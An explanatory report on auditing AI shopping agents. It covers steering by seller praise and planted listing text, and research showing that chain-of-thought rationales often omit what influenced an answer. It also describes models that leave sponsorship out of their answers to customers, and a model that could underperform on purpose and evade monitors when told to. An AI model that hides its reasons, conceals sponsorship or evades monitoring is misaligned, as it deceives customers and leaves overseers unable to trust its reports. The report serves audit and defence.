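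| Labelled fields | 88% | 75% |

Replacing prose that contained praise with fields alone raised nano's correct picks from 49% to 88%. Most of that gain came from removing the praise, because nano chose correctly 84% of the time from prose without it. Mini improved from 89% to 100%, but only because the fields left out the praise. When the praise stayed beside the fields, mini did no better than with prose.

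An inspector can use this method by copying the facts from all five printer listings into a table, with one row for each of the manager's requirements and one for the price. If C's printer has no advantage in the table, the stated facts don't explain the choice. The agent may have responded to the wording, the order, its memory or the operator's instructions, or chosen C by chance. The table is only as reliable as the sellers' entries, so it could include an invented former price. In the payment scam that Zscaler examined, the false licence fee appeared in structured data as well as in hidden text. Wang did not test any way to verify the fields.

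The study is also limited to two small models and choices between two tools. Its results are provisional until two blinded raters check whether any of the praise contains a verifiable claim. Wang will exclude trials where it does. On three kinds of task held back for a final check, stacked praise still raised picks by 35 points on nano and about 31 on mini, but no single kind of praise had a statistically clear effect.

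An earlier exploratory experiment with five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had results in the same direction, although Wang had chosen its tasks because they showed large effects. In three tasks, adding a "Sponsored" label cut picks of the promoted tool by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models. The warning and labels in the e-book experiment had much less effect on human readers, so disclosure may have more effect when agents make the purchases themselves, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly.

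Praise in C's listing doesn't show that C set out to manipulate agents. Wang uses a simple model of two sellers with identical tools to explain why honest sellers would write it. Suppose praise multiplies the odds of being picked by 23, the estimate for nano. If both sellers use it, each gets half the requests. A seller who stops gets only 1/(23 + 1), or about 4%. Unless praise is very expensive to write, each seller does better by using it, whatever the other does, but when both use it they split the requests just as they would if neither did. An inspector should expect praise in many listings, and should check whether A's listing contains as much of it as C's.

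### How often an alarm is right

A marketplace with 100,000 listings can't examine each one by hand, so it will probably use a filter, a program that flags suspicious text. Suppose that the filter catches 90% of planted listings, meaning those into which someone has put text to steer agents, and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If one listing in 1,000 is planted, the probability that a flagged listing really is planted is

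P(planted | flagged) = (0.90 × 0.001) / (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

The marketplace has 100 planted listings and 99,900 clean ones. The filter flags 90 of the planted listings and 999 of the clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged listings are planted. Suspending every flagged seller would punish about eleven innocent sellers for each guilty one.

Catching more of the planted listings would hardly help. Even if a filter caught all of them, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise the share of correct alarms to 47%.

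Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion archived web pages for specific phrases. The phrases matched 20,350 pages, and 9,676 of these (48%) contained a planted instruction. Nearly half the matches were real, even though such pages made up only about one in 124,000, because the phrases hardly ever occur by accident. But searching for such specific phrases misses instructions worded differently, and nobody knows how many this search missed. Many of the false alarms in searches like this come from articles about prompt injection. Google dealt with them by having its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page around it, and then having people check the results.

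An alarm is more likely to be correct when the inspector already has a reason to suspect the listing. Suppose the firm had already used seller A's sales figures to estimate a one in ten chance that C's listing was planted. The same filter's alarm would raise that chance to 91%. The increase is this large only if the earlier suspicion rests on separate evidence. If the suspicion began when someone noticed the same sentence that later triggered the filter, the alarm adds almost nothing.

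Sales language makes this kind of filter unreliable. If half of all clean listings contain praise, a filter that flags praise will flag that half. Even if it also caught every planted listing, only about one in 500 flagged listings would be planted.

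## How much the agent's own reasons prove

If the listings contain nothing worse than ordinary praise, the obvious next step is to ask the agent why it chose seller C's printer. The agent already cited fit, price and the best-seller claim when it placed the office manager's order. Fit and price can't explain why it preferred C's printer to A's, which fits equally well and costs less. The best-seller claim could explain it, but the agent may have cited that too without being influenced by it.

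A rationale is faithful if it describes what caused the choice. Researchers have studied faithfulness mostly with exam questions, where they can repeat a question thousands of times and change one detail. Applying their results to purchases takes some inference.

### Three texts that people call the agent's reasons

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), is text that a model writes before it answers. Each word becomes part of the context for the next, so the trace can affect the choice. It can include anything in that context, such as a phrase in a listing, a saved note or an instruction from the operator, but not printers that the retrieval program left out. It is also unlikely to reveal a preference the model acquired in training, because nothing in the context shows that preference.

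Providers of many leading models show users only a software-written summary of the trace. If the summary doesn't mention the best-seller claim, the reader can't tell whether the trace did. An auditor should ask for the trace itself, though an operator that rents its model from such a provider may have only summaries.

The agent chose first and then wrote the sentence or two of reasons that the manager received. If she asks about the purchase next week, its answer will also be an explanation written after the choice. Neither explanation can have influenced the choice, and the model has no log of its own computation to consult when writing either one. Next week's answer may also be based on less information, because the model will work from whatever the software has kept of the job, perhaps only the order.

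*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one, and didn't mention the lookup. An agent that bought a printer could likewise explain the purchase by describing how a sensible buyer would choose one, rather than how it made its own choice.

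Barez and colleagues also say that the steps in a faithful explanation must matter to the answer, and that the answer must depend on them. The explanation must be complete, disclosing every critical cause. If the agent lists fit, price and popularity but omits an operator's instruction to favour C, its explanation is incomplete even if every word is true. Many researchers overlook this gap. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treat the trace as an account of how the model works and build their methods or safety claims on it.

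### The hint test

Researchers measure faithfulness by planting a cause themselves, so that they know what the rationale ought to mention.

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. If the answer changes to C, they treat the hint as the cause.
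4. They check whether the rationale mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

(switches to the hinted option where the rationale mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

The test works because the model is also asked the question without the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, call an answer "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, and "aligned" if it would have picked that option anyway. The rationale alone may not reveal which it was. The best-seller label on C's printer resembles a hint, and the firm has no run without the label for comparison.

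Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, they arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the arrangement, but gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that the experiment refutes a simple picture in which the question leads to the reasoning and only the reasoning leads to the answer. The reasoning could still have some influence on the answer.

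*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested models that produce long reasoning traces, using six kinds of hint. These included a suggestion from a person, an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, and an answer supposedly obtained without permission. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For hints that involved unauthorised information, Anthropic reports rates of 41% and 19% respectively. The models did not leave out the hints to be brief, since the unfaithful traces were substantially longer than the faithful ones.

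Those two models date from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It used 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs, or seven per question for each model. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models mentioned a hint least often when it was their own earlier answer (35.5%), and next least often when it was a person's suggestion (53.9%).

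As the suggestion hint shows, models change their answers to agree with people. An investigator who asks an agent after a purchase, "Did the best-seller label persuade you?" may get a yes for that reason alone. An open question is safer, and asking it in several fresh sessions is safer still, because contradictory explanations can't all be right.

In a second paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the traces with the answers users see in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested.

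| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Such words appear in the answer in about a third of the cases, and in the answer or the trace in 88%. The difference depends heavily on the model. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers but in 93% of its traces. With Qwen3.5-27B, the trace alone mentioned the hint in only 19.6% of cases.

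These figures are rough. Young searched for keywords, which misses paraphrases and can also count long traces that use words like "source" or "pattern" without discussing the hint. The sample also includes every wrong answer that matched a hint, even if the model had given the same answer without the hint, so some of these errors may have had nothing to do with it.

The kind of cue may matter more for shopping. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A best-seller label looks like helpful information, so if shopping agents behave as DeepSeek-R1 did, they will rarely name such a label as an influence. But one model's results on logic puzzles are weak evidence for that prediction.

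### Who decides what counts as a mention

Suppose a trace includes the sentence "C's printer is a popular, safe choice." One reader will count this as a mention of the best-seller label, while another will want the agent to state that the label affected its decision. Every case researchers score requires this judgment, which they usually leave to a program or another language model.

Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For suggestions from a person, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Elsewhere, Young reports that the largest shift from changing the classifier was 30 points.

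The two papers show how this can reverse a conclusion. When a language model judged the traces, it rated models as faithful about suggestions from a person 53.9% of the time, one of the lowest rates for any type of hint. When Young searched for keywords, the same type of hint appeared somewhere in 97.6% of cases, the highest rate of the six types. Young concedes that the difference in methods may explain the reversal. One likely reason is that a trace can mention the professor who made the suggestion without saying that the professor's view influenced the answer.

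Chen and colleagues' 25% and Young's 89.9% also came from different judges, so the difference between them does not measure how much models improved in a year. An investigator who reads 500 rationales should first write down what counts as a mention, and have a second person score some of the rationales independently.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

A model may settle on an answer first and write its reasons afterwards. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4.

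Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested how early models settle on an answer. They gave five small models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Just before each model began to reason, they recorded its activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

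w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction, and the more closely the activations for a new question point along it, the more likely the model is to answer "yes". A tool that predicts a model's behaviour from its activations is called a probe. The researchers scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no". Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The probe scored above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, using activations from before the model had written any reasoning. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped accuracy most, it scored only 0.69 to 0.88, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

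To test whether this early state causes the answer, the researchers added a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. The reasoning changed to match the new answer. In one example, a model supported its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, models stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. A model built for long reasoning rarely changed its answer when either vector was added.

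Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to detect the influence of hints on three open-weight models, keeping only the runs whose traces did not explicitly mention the hint. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning could predict whether the model would switch to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5-nano could judge this from the whole trace. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though GPT-5-nano is a small model and a stronger one might close some of that gap.

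Another of their probes identified which option the hint had favoured. In two of the models it was right more than 86% of the time, even when the model had not followed the hint. So finding a trace of a cue inside a model does not prove that the cue changed its answer.

An investigator will rarely be able to use a probe, because it requires access to the model's activations, which providers of closed models don't give to outsiders. Mirtaheri and Belkin also had to run every question with and without hints to train their probes to detect influence. An investigator who can rerun a disputed purchase with and without the suspected influence can measure its effect directly and doesn't need a probe.

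These results still affect how much to trust a well-argued trace. Choosing among five printers that all meet the specification seems closer to judging a sentence about sport than to logical deduction. If so, the agent may have chosen C's printer before it wrote any reasons, and a good argument would not be evidence that its reasons led to the choice.

### Why traces are still worth reading

A hint that gives away the answer requires no working out, so a model can use it without writing anything about it. Other influences are harder for a model to use without leaving evidence in its trace. METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models, gave models questions they could not feasibly answer without a clue. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, its trace almost always contained enough information for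 an automated monitor to detect that use. Another AI that reviewed GPT-5's reasoning also caught many cases of cheating in METR's evaluations. A trace can therefore be highly informative even if it fails the hint test.

Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test itself in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* A model's computation happens in many places at once, so a trace that compresses it into a single sequence of text will leave things out. In their view, a trace that omits a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. On questions that take several steps, many of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models. The models also mentioned hints much more often when they had a larger reasoning budget.

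That distinction is of little help to someone investigating a purchase. If the agent chose C because of an instruction from its operator, a trace that omits the instruction lacks the one fact the investigator needs, though it may still accurately describe how the agent compared print speeds.

The essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* comes closest to describing a steered purchase. It argues that information a model never mentions can nudge individual steps of its reasoning while the text remains plausible, so checking for logical errors is unlikely to reveal the influence. It describes this as a minor problem for safety monitoring, because such nudges may cause some harmful behaviour but can't sustain a complex scheme. That is a good reason to keep monitoring traces for sabotage. But steering a purchase doesn't require a complex scheme, since a single nudge is enough when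 two printers are nearly equal.

A trace of the agent's reasoning is more useful as evidence when the influence required the agent to work something out. In the marketplace tests where a listing page showed only the base price, the agent had to calculate the cost of the required configuration. A trace of that calculation should show which price it used. Traces can also record which listings the agent compared and whether it converted the units correctly. They are least reliable for showing whether a phrase such as "best-seller" decided a close choice.

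Traces can also become less revealing when a provider releases a new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model's monitorability, or how well someone can detect its behaviour by reading its trace, had fallen relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its trace and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes went unnoticed while carrying out sabotage tasks. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's documentation called the decrease "substantial".

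OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary text, and reports that it breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. These results come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, so they don't show that Astra conceals its reasons when it shops. But they mean an investigator can't assume that a disclosure rate measured on last year's model still holds. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the trace.

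### What sales assistants leave out

Wu and colleagues used flight-booking tests to study how an operator's financial interest affects the reasons models give. In one experiment, a customer asked to book with an airline that had not paid for promotion. The model also had information about a more expensive flight on a sponsored airline. Many models mentioned the sponsored flight unprompted, and the researchers checked how the models described it.

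They found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but omissions were common. On average, 21% of answers that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price, and 65% didn't say it was sponsored. The table gives the range for four leading models across richer and poorer customers and, where tested, with and without extended reasoning.

| Model | Described the sponsored flight more favourably | Left out the price | Left out the sponsorship |
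|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0–4% | 0% | 95–100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18–51% | 0–9% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3–34% | 0% | 65–74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93–97% | 0% | 35–38% |

An agent's tone was a poor guide to whether it disclosed the sponsorship. Claude's wording almost never favoured the sponsored flight, but Claude almost never revealed the sponsorship either. Grok nearly always praised the sponsored flight, yet it disclosed the sponsorship more often than the other three agents. An auditor looking for biased language would have flagged Grok and passed Claude, and both would have passed a fact-check.

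Longer reasoning did not reliably lead to disclosure either. Claude 4 Sonnet left out the sponsorship in about 45% of answers without extended reasoning, and in 67% to 82% with it. A language model judged the answers, so these figures have the same weakness as the faithfulness scores. They also cover only the answers that customers saw. The reasoning traces may have mentioned the sponsorship more often than the answers did, as Young found with hints, and an operator that kept the traces could check.

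A customer may do better to ask for a comparison before the purchase than for reasons afterwards. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated sponsored-recommendation experiments on 12 models. Adding about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's request removed the sponsorship effect in every model, though this remedy did not apply to harmful sponsored products. The manager can also check a table with prices line by line, which she can't do with the agent's statement that it preferred a best-seller.

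### Agents that doubt a deal and buy it anyway

An agent may buy a product even when it writes down a good reason to avoid it. In November 2026, Manić published a shopping test in Search Engine Journal, without peer review. He had nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google buy Christmas presents from sets of ten invented listings. In 3,240 of the shopping trips, one listing was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a fifth to a quarter of the others'. The models bought the fake in 37% of those trips.

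Manić counted 315 occasions on which a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious. On 137 of them (43%), the model bought the fake anyway. Before buying a fake air fryer, Claude Sonnet wrote that the low price "could be a trap", then decided that nothing in the data pointed to one. The models could have asked the shopper a question before buying, but they did so on 10 of the 315 occasions, each time about slipper size.

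The 43% and 37% figures cover different mixes of models, so comparing them doesn't show whether doubt makes a bad purchase more likely. The 37% covers all nine models, while the doubts come disproportionately from models that show their reasoning. The nine models also bought the fake at very different rates, from never for Claude Opus to 60% of the time for Claude Haiku. Doubt would seem to have helped if most of the recorded doubts came from Haiku, since 43% is well below its usual rate, and to have done harm if they came from models that seldom bought the fake.

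The requests differed too. Models bought the fake in 53% of trips when the shopper wanted the best value and in 19% when the shopper stated no preference. If a request for value draws the model's attention to the suspiciously cheap listing, it could lead to both more written doubts and more purchases. A fair comparison would use the same model and the same kind of request, with and without a written doubt.

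By Manić's counts, the models bought the fake 1,202 times, and about 11% of those purchases came with a recorded doubt. That figure is a minimum, because some models did not show their reasoning. An auditor who searched the rationales for suspicion would have missed most of the bad purchases, even though the fake was designed to be obvious. But each doubt the search found would have pointed to a listing worth examining.

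### What a mention proves and what silence proves

An investigator who finds a cue in the rationale learns much more than one who finds nothing. Suppose, with invented rates, that the rationale mentions a particular cue in 25% of steered purchases and 2% of unsteered ones, and that the investigator begins with a 10% suspicion that this purchase was steered. If the rationale mentions the cue, the probability becomes

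P(steered | mention) = (0.25 × 0.10) / (0.25 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90) ≈ 0.58

If it doesn't, the probability becomes

P(steered | silence) = (0.75 × 0.10) / (0.75 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 0.078

Counting purchases makes the reason plain. Of 1,000 purchases, 100 are steered and 900 are not.

| | Steered | Not steered | Share steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale mentions the cue | 25 | 18 | 58% |
| Rationale doesn't mention it | 75 | 882 | 7.8% |

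A mention of the cue raises the suspicion from 10% to 58%, while an omission lowers it only to 7.8%. Most rationales omit the cue whether or not it had any effect, so an omission is only weak evidence that it had none. Similarly, in experiments with hints, Meek and colleagues found in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* that many models did not mention a misleading cue even when they kept their correct answer.

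Silence would be stronger evidence against steering if the model usually mentioned what influenced it. If it mentioned the influence in 88% of steered purchases, the rate Young found in traces from open-weight models, silence would lower the probability of steering from 10% to about 1.3%. But that rate comes from exam questions and a generous keyword search. Before relying on it, an investigator would have to measure how often the same model mentions cues when it shops.

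A mention can also be very weak evidence. The agent did write that C's printer was a best-seller, but agents may cite popularity in many purchases that nobody steered. If they do so in 20% of unsteered purchases and 25% of steered ones, the mention raises the probability that this purchase was steered only from 10% to 12%.

Now suppose that the trace refers to a company policy of buying from seller C. If the firm has no such policy, an agent would hardly ever write that in an unsteered purchase. If the mention appeared in 1 in 1,000 unsteered purchases and 25% of steered ones, it would raise the probability of steering from 10% to about 97%. The firm can check this explanation, unlike a claim that popularity decided the choice, by looking for the policy in its files and in the agent's saved memory.

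## What to record when the agent chooses

The agent's memory can change after the purchase, and then the firm can no longer check whether it contained such a policy at the time. The listings, rankings and operator's instructions can change too, so the operator has to save all four when the agent chooses.

### Ten fields for one purchase

The record of the printer purchase might look like this, with some details invented.

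| Field | Entry for the printer purchase | Steering it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "A label printer under $150 that meets our specification", with the specification attached | A search that drops a requirement or adds a brand the manager didn't ask for |
| Candidate set and exclusions | Printers A to E, and the next 45 search results with their scores | Entries that crowd out genuine competitors |
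| Exact text received | All five listings, in the form that reached the model | Planted instructions, pages that only agents receive, sales language |
| Order | C, E, B, A, D | A position effect |
| Memory entries read | One note from March, author unknown: "Seller C's units come back for repair less often" | Planted memories |
| Operator instructions | Version 12 in full, which names no seller | Instructions to favour a seller |
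| Model version and settings | Exact version, temperature, reasoning effort | A change in picks that began with a new model |
| Commercial ties | The marketplace pays the operator 2% of every order | The operator's financial interest in the pick |
| Pick | Printer C, $139, 10:42 | An order that differs from what the agent chose |
| Rationale, marked as output | "Fits the specification, costs less than the limit, best-seller" | An unexpected reason, such as a policy the firm doesn't have |

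Exclusions are the hardest to record, because the retrieval program may leave out thousands of entries. A reasonable compromise is to save the search query, the catalogue's version number and the few dozen results ranked just below those the model saw. In Jawad and Brunel's tests, one party usually supplied all five tools that reached the model, and a log of only those five would have looked like ordinary competition. A longer list gives an investigator some chance of finding the genuine tools that ranked lower.

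The operator should save the order of the listings, which takes only a few bytes, along with the model's reasoning effort setting and a list of the pages the agent opened. In 7,000 shopping sessions with five models, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that agents were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, and least likely to inspect those in the middle. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models ran at lower reasoning effort.

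A model's name is not enough to identify it. When *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight-booking tests of Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, while the original results imply about 71%. According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that the provider had changed the model behind the name. An investigator who knew only that the printer agent ran on "GPT-4o" might test a different model from the one that bought the printer.

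The rationale needs a label because it is easily confused with other text. In a first attempt at the same study, an automated judge read the models' private reasoning along with their answers. The reasoning repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the operator's instructions, and the judge counted this as telling the customer about the sponsorship, so the measured rate of concealment was only 3%, which was far too low. Some models also returned their answers in the field meant for reasoning, so the software saved an empty reply. A log should store the reasoning trace, the answer and any later explanation separately, and an operator should read a few saved records to check them.

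Commercial ties belong in the record even when they aren't specific to one seller. With a 2% commission, the operator earns $2.78 on C's printer and $2.38 on A's. The 40-cent difference is hardly a motive for steering one order, but over a million orders it could influence how the operator writes the agent's instructions.

### How one missing field can make a rule undecidable

After an AI agent acts, an auditor may need to determine what it did, whether it followed the rules and who was responsible. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that defensible answers depend on five properties of the record, which they call dimensions.

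| Dimension | The auditor's question | How the printer record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It includes the search but not the results |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits a failed attempt to buy A's printer |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | It lacks the prices of the rejected printers |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It includes the memory note but not its author |
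| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | The operator can edit it without leaving a trace |

Lifecycle coverage can clear a seller as well as incriminate one. Suppose the agent first tried to buy A's printer, learned that it was out of stock and bought C's instead. If the log holds only the successful order, the fallback will look like a preference for C. Nian and colleagues find that retries, fallbacks and approvals are among the things existing tools most often leave out.

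For action recoverability, the researchers measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the average share of necessary details that survive for each one. A log with both the search and the order has full coverage. If an auditor needs four details about each, and the log has all four for the order but only one for the search, the second measure is

(1.00 + 0.25) / 2 = 62.5%

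That average could mislead an operator who uses it as a target. The manager already knows about the order, and the three missing details might be the search results, their ranking and their prices.

The paper's short proof concerns rules that a program can check mechanically. Suppose the firm requires a person's approval whenever the agent buys a printer that costs more than another suitable candidate. To apply the rule, an auditor needs the price and suitability of every candidate, and any approval. Call this set of required fields F. A check has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record can't settle the matter. The proof says that

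if a field f is in F, and no relevant entry contains f, the rule is undecidable.

The result follows almost directly from the definitions, since an auditor can check the rule only if the entries together contain everything in F. Nian and colleagues say the result isn't deep, but it means that if the operator never saves the prices of rejected printers, 10,000 logged orders are no more useful for checking this rule than one. A firm should write down its rules before the agent starts work, list the fields each rule needs, and try the check on a sample purchase.

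The proof does not cover questions that need judgment, such as whether C's printer was a good choice. No set of fields can by itself establish whether the choice was steered, but the record can preserve what an investigator needs to rerun the choice.

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence integrity. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography protects their contents.

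Level 2 uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text, and any change to the text almost certainly gives a different one. The program computes each entry's hash from its contents and the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

If someone alters entry 40, its hash changes, and so do the hashes of all the entries after it. At level 3, the operator also signs the entries with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify them without relying on the operator's system.

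This protection adds little delay. The researchers cite tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against rules and saves a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Some of the researchers built Aegis, and they acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen the case. Aegis also recorded only tool calls and their results, so the tests did not measure how much time saving memory entries or operator instructions would add.

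A firm can ask about all this before it hires an operator. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card", on which the operator states what its agent records, which phases the log covers, which rules can be checked, who can be held responsible, what protects the log and what happens when entries are missing. If the agent makes purchases, the firm should add a question about rejected options, since the card's six questions don't cover them directly.

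### Recording before the order goes out

Many logs come from the agent's own software, which writes an entry after or alongside each action. If the program crashes after it pays but before it writes the entry, the payment goes unrecorded. If the agent is following a planted instruction, it may write a false entry or none.

Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, describes an open-source system that records an agent's action before it takes effect. The system writes the proposal, the decision to allow it and any approval to a signed, hash-chained log. The action can go ahead only once this record is stored so that it will survive a crash. In a test of the log itself, Arslan killed the program that writes it 81,033 times over 72 hours and found no damage to the log's integrity.

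Janus enforces the rule only when it runs as a Model Context Protocol proxy between the agent and its tools. As a proxy, it holds back the order for C's printer until the record is safe. When developers build Janus into their own program, the rule holds only if that program follows it. If the program ignored a refusal and paid anyway, the log would show the refusal, and only the payment provider's records would show that the money had been sent.

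The proxy makes a missing record more suspicious. An operator can normally blame a gap on a crash, but if an order had to wait for its record, a crash shouldn't leave the order without one. Switching to a backup can still lose a record, though. In one test, Arslan killed the main system while it was writing and switched to a backup copy, which had lost one of 40 records that the system had confirmed as saved. An investigator should therefore ask whether a backup took over on the day of the order.

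An approval also has to be tied to exactly what the person approved. While designing an experiment, Arslan found that Janus could apply an approval for a payment of 100 to a payment of 1,000,000, after the agent changed the amount while the request was pending. Janus's own audit found nothing wrong because it checked each entry separately, and each was valid by itself. Arslan fixed the fault and then had to block five other ways it could occur. If the office manager approves a purchase, her approval should specify the printer, the seller and the price, and an auditor should compare all three with the final order.

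### When the operator is the suspect

Signatures protect the log from tampering by anyone except the holder of the key. The operator holds the key, so if it steered the purchase toward C, it could write a second log in which its instructions named no seller, and sign that one instead. Those signatures would also be valid because, as Arslan points out, a signature proves who wrote a log but not that it is the only one.

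A simple defence is to give someone else the latest hash at the time of purchase. The operator could include it in the manager's order confirmation email. If the operator later rewrote any earlier entry, the hash in her email would no longer match the log. Arslan cites Agent Flight Recorder, a system that posts such hashes on a public blockchain. Janus can check a log against a hash that the auditor got elsewhere, but it doesn't yet publish hashes itself.

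This prevents the operator from changing its account later, but an operator that expects an investigation could leave its instruction to favour C out of the log from the start. To detect the omission, an auditor needs copies held by parties with different interests. The firm has the manager's request, and the marketplace can save the search results and listings it sent. The payment provider has the amount and the payee. If the operator rents its model, the model's provider received the full prompt, including the instruction. A prompt longer than the one in the operator's log would be strong evidence that the operator had left something out.

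This comparison has practical limits. The model's provider may have deleted its copy or refuse to hand it over, and if the operator runs its own model, no outside provider has a copy. Nian and colleagues list combining partial logs from several parties as an unsolved problem. The firm could also run its own recording proxy between the agent and the marketplace, which would give it an independent copy of the search results and the order, but not of the operator's instructions or the agent's memory.

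### Privacy and storage

The fullest record is also the most intrusive. A consumer's shopping requests may reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a shortage of money, and the agent's memory may hold notes from unrelated tasks. EU data-protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between this requirement and detailed logs, and don't claim to resolve it.

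The operator can avoid some of the conflict by treating the fields differently. The listings contain little personal data, so the operator can usually keep them in full. It can encrypt the request and the memory entries, and give the key only to an auditor who is investigating that purchase. Janus lets an operator erase a person's data by destroying its encryption key, which leaves the chain of hashes intact. However, Janus has no method yet for disposing of expired records.

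The firm could also delete the text after some months and keep only its hash. If seller C later produces a copy of its listing, the hash will confirm whether it is the one the agent read, but nobody can recover a lost listing from its hash. The proof about missing fields also applies to deletion and redaction, so once the rejected prices are gone from the record, the firm can no longer check its rule about cheaper printers.

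Storage is a smaller burden. In one of Arslan's tests, a log of 100 million events took up 46 gibibytes, or about 500 bytes per event, and a laptop verified all of it in 254.5 seconds. A purchase record is larger because it includes the listings. In a set of shopping tests in *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the source text for each request averaged about 3,900 words, or roughly 25 kilobytes. At that size, a million purchases would take up about 25 gigabytes. Saving the complete code of every web page would take much more space.

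### What payment rules and tracing tools record

The payment records and traces of agent activity that a company already keeps may not provide this evidence. Payment records mostly concern authorization. Under EU rules that Arslan cites, the code that authenticates an electronic payment becomes invalid if the amount or the payee changes. That would prevent the kind of substitution Arslan found in Janus. For the printer, the code ties the authorization to $139 and seller C, but it doesn't record A's offer of $119.

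Researchers have also proposed signed tokens that record what a user has permitted an agent to do. Nian and colleagues note that such a token covers only the moment of authorization. It could show that the manager's agent had permission to buy a label printer for less than $150, but that permission is not in dispute.

Tracing tools record more of the agent's work, including prompts, tool calls and errors. They were designed mainly to help developers monitor and debug agents, and Nian and colleagues find that they generally don't protect records from alteration or identify who was responsible. They also have no obvious event to record when the agent chooses, because the choice happens inside the model, so the trace contains a search, some model output and then an order.

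The trace contains the rejected options only if it includes the full search result. Aegis saves each tool's output, so it would capture the five listings. But software between the search and the model may shorten or reorder the results, and the trace may not include the version the model received. It will also lack any entries that the retrieval program left out, unless the search tool reports them. A company can test its own tracing tool by picking one finished purchase and trying to list the rejected printers and their prices from the trace, in the order the model saw them.

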